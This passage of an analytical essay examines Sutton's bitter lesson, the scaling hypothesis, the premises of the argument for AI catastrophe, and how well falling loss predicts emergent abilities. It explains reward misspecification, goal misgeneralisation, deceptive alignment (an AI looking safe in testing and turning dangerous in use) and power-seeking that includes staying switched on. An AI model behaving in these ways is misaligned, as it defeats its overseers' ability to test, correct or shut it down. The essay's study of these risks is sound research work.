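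Support for the bitter lesson also depends on which cases are chosen. Nielsen notes that in factoring large whole numbers, better algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress than faster chips. People may reply that factoring isn't AI, but if AI means only the problems that explicit human knowledge can't solve, the bitter lesson is partly true by definition.

Within the usual boundaries of AI, later evidence mostly supports Sutton. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study that found "a strong adherence" to the lesson's principles in 20 years of papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference. It also cites experiments in which general techniques for stabilising training beat improvements specific to reinforcement learning. The experiments are better evidence, because published papers show what researchers have come to prefer and only indirectly what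 works.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton in *A Better Lesson* about a week after the essay appeared. He mainly argued that human ingenuity was still just as necessary but had moved elsewhere. People still had to design a suitable network and training procedure for most problems. They also had to assemble and label the data, which Brooks thought built in knowledge just as much as programming it directly would.

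Brooks's example was a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which a network for self-driving cars misread as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can recognise red under different lighting. Tens of millions of training images had not taught the network to do the same. Engineers could program in a correction for lighting, or they could collect and label images until the network learned one. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to claim that the second option uses no human knowledge.

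Brooks also objected to the amount of computing, power and money the approach required. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year towards twenty. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. Many of the new networks were so expensive to train that only very large companies could afford it, and special chips that saved power would tie the hardware to one kind of network.

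Cost did not stop the approach, though the warnings about it were fair. Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, which is too much for most university departments but very little for a large company or a government. Nielsen agreed that the fall in the price of computation would slow, but thought a further factor of a million or more was possible over the next few decades. The worry about specialised chips became less serious once a single design, the transformer, worked for both text and images.

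Sutton and Brooks disagree less about ingenuity than the titles of their essays suggest. In the 2026 podcast Sutton said that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", as long as the algorithms scale with computation. A commenter on Brooks's post, who thought both men were right, pointed out that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones, and that it is not obvious how to achieve this. Brooks's argument about training data is harder to answer, and it applies even more strongly to language models, which learn from text that people wrote.

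### Are language models an example of the bitter lesson?

Many people cite the bitter lesson as a reason to scale up language models, but Sutton himself has doubts. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

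Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that people get locked into the approach they know. Developers have since done much of what Patel described, adding more and more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and their models have kept improving.

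Sutton had set out the alternative earlier that year with David Silver, a former student who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argued that AI had used up, or soon would, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that imitating people can't produce theorems or technologies nobody has discovered yet. It proposed that AI agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, so that the data improves as the agent does. Rewards would come from measurable outcomes, such as a student's exam results, instead of a person's judgement of whether an action looks good.

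One of their main examples was AlphaProof, the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more from its own experience of working with a formal proving system. But AlphaProof shows that a system can start with human knowledge and go well beyond it, which counts against what Sutton told Patel.

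Andrew Trask made a different objection in OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*. He accepted that babies and animals don't learn by imitation, but argued that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation, because a system that discarded everything people and nature have learned would have to work it all out again. If computation is the scarce resource, that is a reason to learn from human text.

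Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, goes further than Sutton and doubts that language models support the lesson at all. For the games Sutton used as examples, a program can generate unlimited training data from the rules, but much of what a language model has to learn is human knowledge. Rogers accepts that *synthetic data*, which a program generates for training, can teach a model the form of a summary. But it can't supply new facts to summarise, which must keep coming from people. This argument is good for facts but weaker for mathematics, where a program can check proofs that no person wrote.

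By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They had made enormous scaling possible, but the internet is finite, and he expected their reliance on it to hold them back. In July, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sutton had left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company. Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the figure Brooks had given for the human brain.

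In the podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. His co-founder, Khurram Javed, added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. The interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulations and keep correcting them. Sutton now has a company to promote, though he held similar views before he founded it.

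In Gwern's terms, Sutton rejects the strong scaling hypothesis. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, and Patel summarises Sutton as believing that no amount of scaling will make up for this without a new design. If Sutton is right, progress in language models is weaker evidence that dangerous AI is near. But he and Silver thought the shift to learning from experience was imminent, and that existing technology was a good enough foundation for it. The shift would not make AI easier to understand, either. Silver and Sutton expect agents to discover ways of thinking more efficient than human language, and they wrote that AlphaProof already proves theorems "in a manner quite different to human mathematicians".

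## How the two claims became premises of the argument for AI catastrophe

Warnings that AI might destroy humanity are older than the scaling hypothesis and the bitter lesson. Early writers mostly expected dangerous AI to arrive when somebody worked out the principles of intelligence and wrote them into a program, which is nearly the opposite of what the two claims say. By 2025 the best-known version of the warning was about large networks that nobody, including their makers, understands.

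### AI as something to design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did much to shape early thinking about advanced AI. In a 1999 mailing-list post, he defined a *seed AI* as one that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite it. Each rewrite would make the AI better at the next, until it reached the limits of its hardware or could invent nanotechnology. People would have to write the first version, and by May 2000 he thought they could. Announcing *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a guide to building one, he wrote, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divided a mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

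*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treated safety as a design problem too, and described the features and mental architecture that a benevolent AI would need. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, took chip-making as a model. Engineers can't patch a chip after selling it, so they prove the design correct, even for chips with 155 million transistors. A person chooses the intermediate steps, one program builds the formal proof, and a simpler one checks it. An AI might check changes to its own code in a similar way, and so keep its goals through any number of rewrites. But a proof needs an exact statement of what each part should do, which exists only if somebody designed the parts.

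In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky also had little hope of making another team's AI safe by giving the team results when it was already on the brink of disaster. He thought the team would have had to work with safety in mind "from the ground up".

On this view, researchers lacked the right ideas while unused computing power accumulated. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, named the result *computing overhang*. If chips keep getting cheaper while the right algorithms stay undiscovered, there will be enough hardware at the time of the discovery to run an enormous number of copies of the AI. These might think thousands or millions of times faster than people and soon outnumber them. The scaling hypothesis instead assumes that researchers already have the algorithm and lack only the hardware. This makes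 a large difference to forecasting, because forecasters can plot the price of chips but can't date a discovery in advance.

Early writers on AI risk considered neural networks. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* lists them as one of several routes to general intelligence, alongside seed AI and approximations to a formal theory. But the neural network route it describes involved building dozens of separate components and piecing them together, which is closer to what Gwern called the weak scaling hypothesis than to GPT-3.

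### AI without a theory of intelligence

In November 2016 the safety researcher Paul Christiano asked what would follow if people built advanced AI without learning anything new about intelligence. He called such AI *prosaic AGI* and gave it a better than 10 percent chance (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly a person's range of abilities). One of his reasons was that for 30 years learning algorithms with a lot of computation had done surprisingly well against methods that required an understanding of how to think. Sutton made nearly the same argument in "The Bitter Lesson" more than two years later.

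Christiano also argued that a programmer in 2016 could already write a reinforcement-learning program that might become superhuman with enough computing power and some adjustment, but that nobody could write one that would make such a system pursue its users' wishes. Building the system wouldn't necessarily teach anyone how. He thought humanity would probably cope, but that the chance of a very bad outcome was unreasonably high, so research should start at once on the kind of AI that already existed. The same year, MIRI published its own agenda for machine learning, in which Taylor et al. (2016) sought methods that would still work on far more capable systems and rejected any that relied on the system failing to discover a certain fact or think of a certain strategy.

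GPT-3 made the prosaic route look much more likely. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern also used it to criticise the experts who had been reassuring the public, saying that they had "no coherent model of how AI progress happens" and learned nothing from failed predictions. Gwern argued that they would offer the same reassurances whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true, so the reassurances were not evidence either way. If Gwern was right, this removed one reason to think dangerous AI was far off, but it wasn't a reason to think it was near. For that, Gwern pointed to how little GPT-3 had cost. It cost about a ten-thousandth as much as the Manhattan Project, so even spending a hundred times more would come to only about a hundredth of that project's cost.

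In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded much of this research, used the same kind of reasoning to estimate when advanced AI might arrive. A review that Open Philanthropy last updated in 2016 had already suggested that it was easier to predict how much computation a sum of money would buy in 20 years than what kind of machine would do the computing. Cotra's method likewise needs no theory of how the AI would think. One version, as described on a wiki page titled *GPT-3*, assumes that a human-level AI would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second to run. At ten operations per parameter, it would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, thousands of times as many as GPT-3.

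Scaling laws then give the compute needed for training. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann's team published later, training would take 6 × 10¹⁵ × 2 × 10¹⁶, or 1.2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly 400 million times GPT-3's compute. Trends in hardware, algorithms and spending give the year in which somebody could afford it. That date depends heavily on the initial guess that a network of about that size, trained in about that way, would be enough.

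The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* argues that even if a sufficiently good text predictor would be intelligent, we don't know when anyone will get close to building one. Enthusiasts expected the next affordable increase in scale to bring a real gain in intelligence, usually on the grounds that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had done so. That was weak evidence at the time. Later generations of models have made it much stronger, but they still don't show how many more steps it would take to get there.

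The new systems also changed how writers expected AI to go wrong. Richard Ngo and colleagues restated the older arguments for AI that learns by deep learning. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draw on that work for two kinds of failure:

- In *reward misspecification*, developers reward the wrong thing by accident. One program received rewards for points in a boat-racing game, and steered in circles to collect points instead of winning the race.
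- In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right, but the system learns an aim that matches it only in training. One program had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and learned to pick up shields. It went on picking them up in places with no monsters, where they were a waste of effort.

Neither failure needs a program that understands or rewrites its own code.

By 2025 some writers were building the case for AI catastrophe around both scaling and the lack of understanding of how models work. *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (Growiec, 2025) opens by stating that nobody truly understands what happens inside modern neural networks, and adds that scaling laws keep making them more capable. The most widely read version of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Its second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted" (*Resources for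 Chapter 2*, on the book's website). Researchers also commonly describe models as grown. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares training a language model to raising a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works.

Yudkowsky had once announced a theory of general intelligence. But *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page on the book's website, says that attempts to understand intelligence met with "years of dead ends and stagnation", while the field advanced by growing AIs. It compares the present state of AI to alchemy before chemistry. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had made the same comparison in 2019, but he meant it as praise. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that if you give a network compute and data, "it will do amazing things".

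Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on scaling alone, however. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?* they describe the transformer as a large breakthrough by a handful of people at Google, and warn that the next one "might or might not" push AI past a critical threshold. They could therefore still expect dangerous AI soon if making language models larger stopped improving them, but they would be relying on a discovery whose timing nobody can predict.

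### The argument in four premises

Writers on AI risk word the argument differently, but a version that uses both claims needs something like these premises:

1. Training general networks with enough compute and data is sufficient to produce dangerous abilities, such as planning, persuading or breaking into computers better than people can.
2. Developers will soon buy that much compute.
3. Training doesn't give developers an understanding of how the trained system works, and nobody will gain that understanding by other means in time.
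4. People cannot safely trust a powerful system that nobody understands.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that powerful AI is coming soon, and premise 3 implies that nobody will understand it. Together with premise 4, these conclusions imply that people will soon have powerful AI that they can't safely trust.

The first premise is the strong scaling hypothesis applied to particular abilities. The second is about money and supply, and support for one is easily mistaken for support for the other. When an interviewer asked one of the book's authors whether superintelligence was possible, he answered that people at the companies say they are trying to build it. Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, objects that trying to build something doesn't make it possible, and that these people profit if investors believe them. The objection is sound,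 because a company's ambition is decent evidence that it will spend the money but very weak evidence that the spending will produce superintelligence.

The third premise is that training leaves developers ignorant of what they have made, and that understanding won't come in time. The argument needs both halves. Few specialists dispute the first. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem, and it later repeated this to the British Parliament. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the book's website, recounts how interpretability researchers publicly rejected the claim and one of the firm's partners eventually conceded that it was untrue. The second half is a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way it needs to go.

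The conclusion that people could not safely trust the AI is also weaker than the claim that it would harm them. Bales and colleagues set out a further argument that it could cause a catastrophe. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with goals of its own might seek them. If it were capable enough, it might succeed, and people would be in its way. Critics dispute whether future systems will have goals of the relevant kind, and whether seizing power would help achieve them. Someone who accepts all four numbered premises but rejects this further argument would regard advanced AI as risky because it is not understood, but would not know how large the risk is.

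### The black-box version

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), researchers at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, give a version of the argument without dates in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*. They observe that people have so far developed technology largely by understanding the relevant mechanisms. AI developers instead start with a random system and repeatedly modify it towards the behaviour they want, so they don't know what mechanisms it ends up using. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted consequences than well-understood ones, and if such a system is powerful, the consequences may be catastrophic.

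This is easier to defend than the fourth premise above because it only compares two kinds of technology. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, the argument shows only that the risk from AI is unusually high, not how high. If an ordinary technology had a one in a billion chance of ending humanity, a technology a hundred times as dangerous would still have only a one in ten million chance.

Their other counterargument is that developing things without understanding them may not be so rare. Drug development appears to involve a lot of trial and error, with little knowledge of how the drugs work. This counts against the claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", as quoted in AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025). So does the fact that farmers bred better crops for thousands of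 years before anyone knew about genes.

But the comparison with drugs has limits. People accept drugs that nobody fully understands because they can try them on a few patients, watch what happens and withdraw them if necessary. Such trials work because a pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy. Bales and colleagues describe a way this kind of testing could fail for AI, *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI appears safe during development and becomes dangerous once it is in use. If AI can do this, good behaviour in a trial would no longer be good evidence of safety, so understanding matters more for AI than for medicine.

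The gardening image can also mislead by suggesting that developers have no control. A hostile review in Mind Matters summarizes part of the book's argument as the claim that when you grow something, "you lose control over what it becomes." That is false, because farmers and dog breeders have a great deal of control over what they raise. The argument needs only the claim that developers lack enough control for the stakes involved. Soares makes a claim closer to this one on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he says that developers get AIs that do things nobody wanted and have very little ability to make them care about good things.

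### Opacity comes from learning, imminence from scaling

Deep Blue shows that imminence and opacity are separate, though they often appear together. Its strength came largely from computation, yet according to Yudkowsky and Soares, its engineers could say what every number inside it meant and roughly how changing that number would change its play. They would not have added a part without knowing its purpose.

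Deep Blue's engineers could not predict its moves. If they could have, they would have been as good at chess as it was. Kasparov thought he saw an "alien intelligence" in its play, and Hans Moravec, whom *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes, remarked that its creators didn't understand chess well enough to share his appreciation. But they knew what the machine was searching for and how it judged a position. Yudkowsky explained in 2008 why that can be enough. When a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, he can't guess a single turn, but he knows where they will end up. For a system to be legible in the sense that matters here, people need to know what it is aiming at and how, but not which actions it will take.

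A trained network can be opaque without being large. In the same chapter Yudkowsky retells a story, which he says may be apocryphal, about US Army researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. The network correctly sorted another hundred photographs they had kept back, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it on its own pictures. The researchers' tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. True or not, the story involves only a hundred training photographs and no unusual amount of compute. The researchers could not see what rule their network had learned because they had not written it.

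Trained networks are hard to understand because nobody decided what their variables mean, and their size makes that problem worse. The main rival explanation is size itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) attributes the mystery to the "sheer inhuman number of variables" behind each word that a language model produces. More variables surely take longer to understand, but a telephone directory with a billion entries is perfectly legible because somebody decided what each column means.

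The bitter lesson therefore doesn't imply opacity on its own. Deep Blue shows that search, one of Sutton's two methods, can achieve a lot while remaining legible. Opacity comes from learning, the other method, and from Sutton's advice that researchers leave the discoveries to the machine. If search alone had been enough for language, AI might have become powerful just as quickly without becoming opaque.

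So evidence against one conclusion may not weaken the other. If larger models stopped improving, nobody would understand the existing ones any better, and learning to interpret networks easily would not make them less capable. Both conclusions could be weakened if dangerous abilities turned out to require components that people have to design by hand, because training and compute would then not be sufficient and people would understand at least those components.

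### Does predictable scaling contradict opacity?

Developers can forecast a model's loss before training it, sometimes across many orders of magnitude of compute. This seems hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody understands what is going on, since engineers can't usually make such forecasts about things they don't understand.

The usual reply separates *training insight* (knowing how to train a capable system) from *model insight* (knowing how the trained system works). Scaling laws belong to training insight. In an interview with Persuasion, the interpretability researcher David Bau describes training without difficulty but calls it a mystery how the network does the task inside. The blogger segyges writes that no one can tell from the training code what poem a model will write when asked, or what it will do if it doesn't comply, so people find out by trying.

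Yudkowsky and Soares add that a correct explanation can be at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds wants to hear about gears. An answer about quantum fields would be true, since the gears consist of them, but useless. Similarly, the rules for multiplying a network's numbers and adjusting them in training fully determine what it does, but a person who knows all these rules can still be unable to explain why it does something unexpected.

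The reply is good, but it overstates how sharply the two kinds of insight differ. Radford's team guessed that GPT-2 would write a summary after "TL;DR:" because they knew what web pages contain, so knowledge of the training did help them predict the model's behaviour. That knowledge stops being reliable when the same training could produce different programs. A program that picks up shields only when monsters are near earns the same reward as one that picks them up everywhere, as long as there are always monsters. A developer can't tell from the reward or the score which program training has produced, and model insight would help with this.

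Writers who say that nobody understands AI should say which kind of understanding they mean. Growiec writes that nobody can control what happens inside neural networks. That claim is too strong if it includes training, where developers choose the data, the rewards and the size of the model.

Ignorance about how abilities arise also complicates the argument that dangerous AI is near, because it widens the range of possible dates at both ends. Scaling laws don't give the loss at which a dangerous ability appears, and Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. If nobody can make such predictions, dangerous AI could arrive with the next model or need a thousand times more compute than anyone expects. A person who stresses this ignorance can fairly say that dangerous AI *could* come soon, which is how the imminence claim is worded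 here, but to say that it *will*, they would need some of the knowledge that, according to the opacity premise, nobody has.

### If only one conclusion holds

If dangerous AI were near but its developers could see how it works, most of the reason to fear an AI that hides its aims until it is too late would be gone, because developers could look for those aims before releasing it. They would still have to fix what they found, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn that reading what is going on inside an AI "doesn't automatically let you arrange it to your liking". They would also have to act on what they saw. Bales and colleagues argue that they might not, because some people will refuse to take the danger seriously and because companies and governments will be competing. People who want to use AI to do harm would also remain a problem, and might even find an AI easier to misuse if they can see how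 it works.

If AI stays opaque but dangerous abilities are many decades away, people have time to learn how it works. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most pessimistic people in this debate, believe that intelligence can be understood in principle. One of their reasons in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable* is that some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, which suggests a stable calculation in the brain that a mature science could describe. They grant that ChatGPT might remain hard to understand after decades of study, but then people could build something else. With enough time, the argument becomes a case for funding research and for not relying on opaque systems in the meantime.

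The calendar date therefore matters only because it affects whether understanding or dangerous ability comes first. On Clearer Thinking, Soares likewise says that building superhuman AI "anytime soon" would be a death sentence if people use something like modern methods with something like today's understanding. Five years might be enough if interpretability progressed quickly, but even fifty would not help if nobody made progress on it.

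Some of the case for catastrophe does not depend on either conclusion. The power-seeking argument that Bales and colleagues review has no premise about when AI will arrive or how opaque it will be. A hand-built AI in 2150 could still have a badly chosen goal, and people could be in the way of that goal. Yudkowsky raised this fear about seed AI long before the work on scaling laws.

People who accept both conclusions can still disagree about how worried to be. Christiano took seriously the prospect of powerful AI that teaches its makers nothing about intelligence, yet in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* he expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI did. He thought there were several "saving throws", or ways for one thing to go right after another had gone wrong. He also set a lower bar for success. By his account, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody ever creates an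 unaligned intelligence, while he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when they built them.

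## How well falling loss predicts what a model can do

The first premise of the argument for catastrophe is about abilities, so a loss curve can support it only if loss predicts ability. Loss roughly predicts overall performance, since models with lower loss generally do better across a large collection of tests. But it often fails to predict a single ability, and researchers disagree about whether abilities really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people score them.

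### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects cases of models suddenly improving at a task as they grew. It calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The score on such a task stays near chance over a wide range of compute and then rises.

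On a set of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the one with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. LaMDA, a family of Google models, made the same jump only at about 10²³ FLOP. A forecast for LaMDA based on GPT-3's results would have underestimated the training compute needed by a factor of about five.

Progress was harder to predict on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its design was at fault because it reads text only from left to right. Chinchilla also failed. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters, on about eight times GPT-3's compute. PaLM scored above chance, although extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted no improvement.

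### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The answer is right only if all ten steps are, which has probability p¹⁰. The model therefore solves 35 percent of such problems when p is 0.9 and 90 percent when p is 0.99. The table also includes a problem of a hundred steps.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 10 right | Chance of getting all 100 right |
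| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 10.7% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |

A tester who marks only whole answers would see the model go from failing almost all ten-step problems to solving them reliably, even though its success rate on a single step had less than doubled. On hundred-step problems, the tester would see almost no correct answers until the model got about 95 percent of single steps right.

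The average loss would hardly change, as in Gwern's pronoun example. If each step is one token, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss on that token from 0.105 to 0.010. If such tokens make up a thousandth of the text, the average falls by less than 0.0001.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this reasoning to argue that most emergent abilities are an illusion. They looked at the abilities that people had called emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, and found that more than 92 percent appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an answer that exactly matches the correct one, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

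They then rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by counting how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, and the jumps turned into steady improvement. They also asked the smaller models many more questions, enough to detect a very low success rate, and found that these models did better than chance. Finally, they made small image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough score. Nobody had reported emergence in such networks, so this was good evidence that a scoring rule can produce a jump without any sudden change in the network.

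### Replies to the mirage argument

All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. Someone breaking into a computer needs every step of the attack to work, and a proof is invalid if any step is false. If an ability is dangerous only when the whole task succeeds, a sudden rise in whole-task success matters even if the model's skill at each step has improved smoothly. The mirage argument is more useful to forecasters, because it means they can track the model's skill at each step.

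Predicting success at a long task also requires knowing how the steps combine. The formula p¹⁰ assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. A model that checks its work can recover from a wrong step, and so can succeed at long tasks much more often than the table suggests. Developers can train a model to do this after pretraining, so its pretraining loss doesn't reflect the improvement.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. Wei and colleagues had considered whether exact matching was hiding gradual gains, but they thought this was at best a partial explanation, because they also saw jumps on tasks where the model only chooses between categories. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and recorded their loss and test scores along the way. On MMLU and on school mathematics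 problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The threshold remained when they used smoother scores.

A model's loss depends on the probability it gives to the correct text, but its choice on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong answer 0.15. After more training, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.35. The model's loss on the right answer has fallen, but it now gets the question wrong. In a 2024 follow-up to the mirage paper, Schaeffer and other colleagues identified this dependence on the wrong options as a main reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast.

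### How often the forecasts work

Loss is a better guide to ability than size is. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters at many points in training. Models with the same perplexity did about equally well on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, whatever their size. Du and colleagues found much the same for models with equal loss. An important limitation of both studies is that the models were closely related and had not gone through extensive reinforcement learning.

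Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its researchers predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They used the logarithm of the success rate, which would remove the sudden rise in the ten-step example because the logarithm of p¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of p. The forecast was close for most of the problems. But on another test, which asked whether a bet had been worth taking, GPT-4 reversed the trend of earlier models, which had got worse with size because they judged the bet by its outcome.

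Such successes may be unrepresentative. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on *downstream* scaling laws, which forecast scores on tasks instead of loss, and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. In the others, it might jump, get worse with scale, go up and down, or show no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could completely alter the result.

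It is much easier to predict whether the next model will be better overall than whether it will be able to do a particular task. When scores are averaged over many tasks, a jump on one task and a dip on another partly cancel out, as do random errors in the scores. Gadre and colleagues (2024) forecast the average error of language models over a set of tasks using about a twentieth of the compute it took to train the models.

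### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

Another account is that abilities do appear suddenly, and the smooth loss curve hides this. In a 2021 online comment, Gwern guessed that the curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of "stacked sigmoids", or S-shaped curves, each showing a single skill going from absent to present. Because these transitions would happen at different points, the total would fall smoothly.

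Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a similar idea into mathematics in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They supposed that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most useful pieces first. Number the pieces 1, 2, 3 and so on in order of usefulness, and suppose that piece k matters for a share of the text proportional to

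1 / k^(1+α)

A network that has learned the first n pieces still makes avoidable errors wherever a prediction depends on a piece it hasn't learned. Adding up the shares of the unlearned pieces gives a remaining loss roughly proportional to 1/n^α, which is a power law. If the number of pieces a network can hold grows in proportion to its parameters, the loss is also a power law in the number of parameters, as researchers observe.

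If α is 0.34, Chinchilla's exponent for model size, and every piece removes the same amount of error wherever it applies, then the thousandth piece would account for about 0.003 percent of the avoidable loss. Even if that piece completed a dangerous ability, learning it would not visibly change the loss curve.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem made up of many separate puzzles, some far more common than others. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, yet its average loss fell along a power law. The evidence for real language is weaker. The researchers grouped tokens by how a small language model's parameters would have to change for the model to predict them better. Some groups looked like distinct skills, such as continuing a numbered list. The group sizes roughly fitted the theory, but they called this finding tentative.

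The training records that Xia and colleagues studied offer some support for this. At a given perplexity, models of very different sizes were improving mostly on the same tokens, while their predictions of other tokens stayed the same or temporarily got worse. So the average loss hides uneven learning, and large and small models seem to learn in a similar order. But when predictions of a group of tokens improve together over part of a training run, they don't necessarily reflect a separate skill that the network acquires all at once.

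Both accounts can be true of different abilities. Michaud and colleagues distinguish behaviour that depends on one piece of knowledge, which should appear suddenly, from behaviour that depends on many, which should improve gradually. Planning an attack presumably requires many pieces, so people might see partial success first. But if a model already has all but one of them, learning the last could make a large difference. The theory explains how loss can fall smoothly while some abilities appear suddenly, but nobody can use it to predict when a dangerous ability will appear, because nobody has a list of the pieces that ability requires.

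### OpenAI's loss figures

Until late 2026, outsiders could not compare loss with ability in the strongest commercial models because the labs kept their loss figures secret. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other methods mostly put this intelligence to use. If so, prediction error should be a good measure of progress.

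Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI tested 13 models, before post-training, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. OpenAI reported the results as *log-perplexity*, another name for the loss.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

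These differences look small for such large changes in ability. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent on average (the geometric mean). A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent, and the middle of Pachocki's window to 50 percent. An outsider who saw only the move from 37 to 47 percent would not guess that a model had gone from writing simple programs to solving open mathematical problems.

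Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example was finding a successor to the present method of monitoring a model by reading the reasoning it writes down. But he wrote "I don't know what those capabilities will be" about the abilities he expected in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, so he couldn't tell companies what they would be guarding against.

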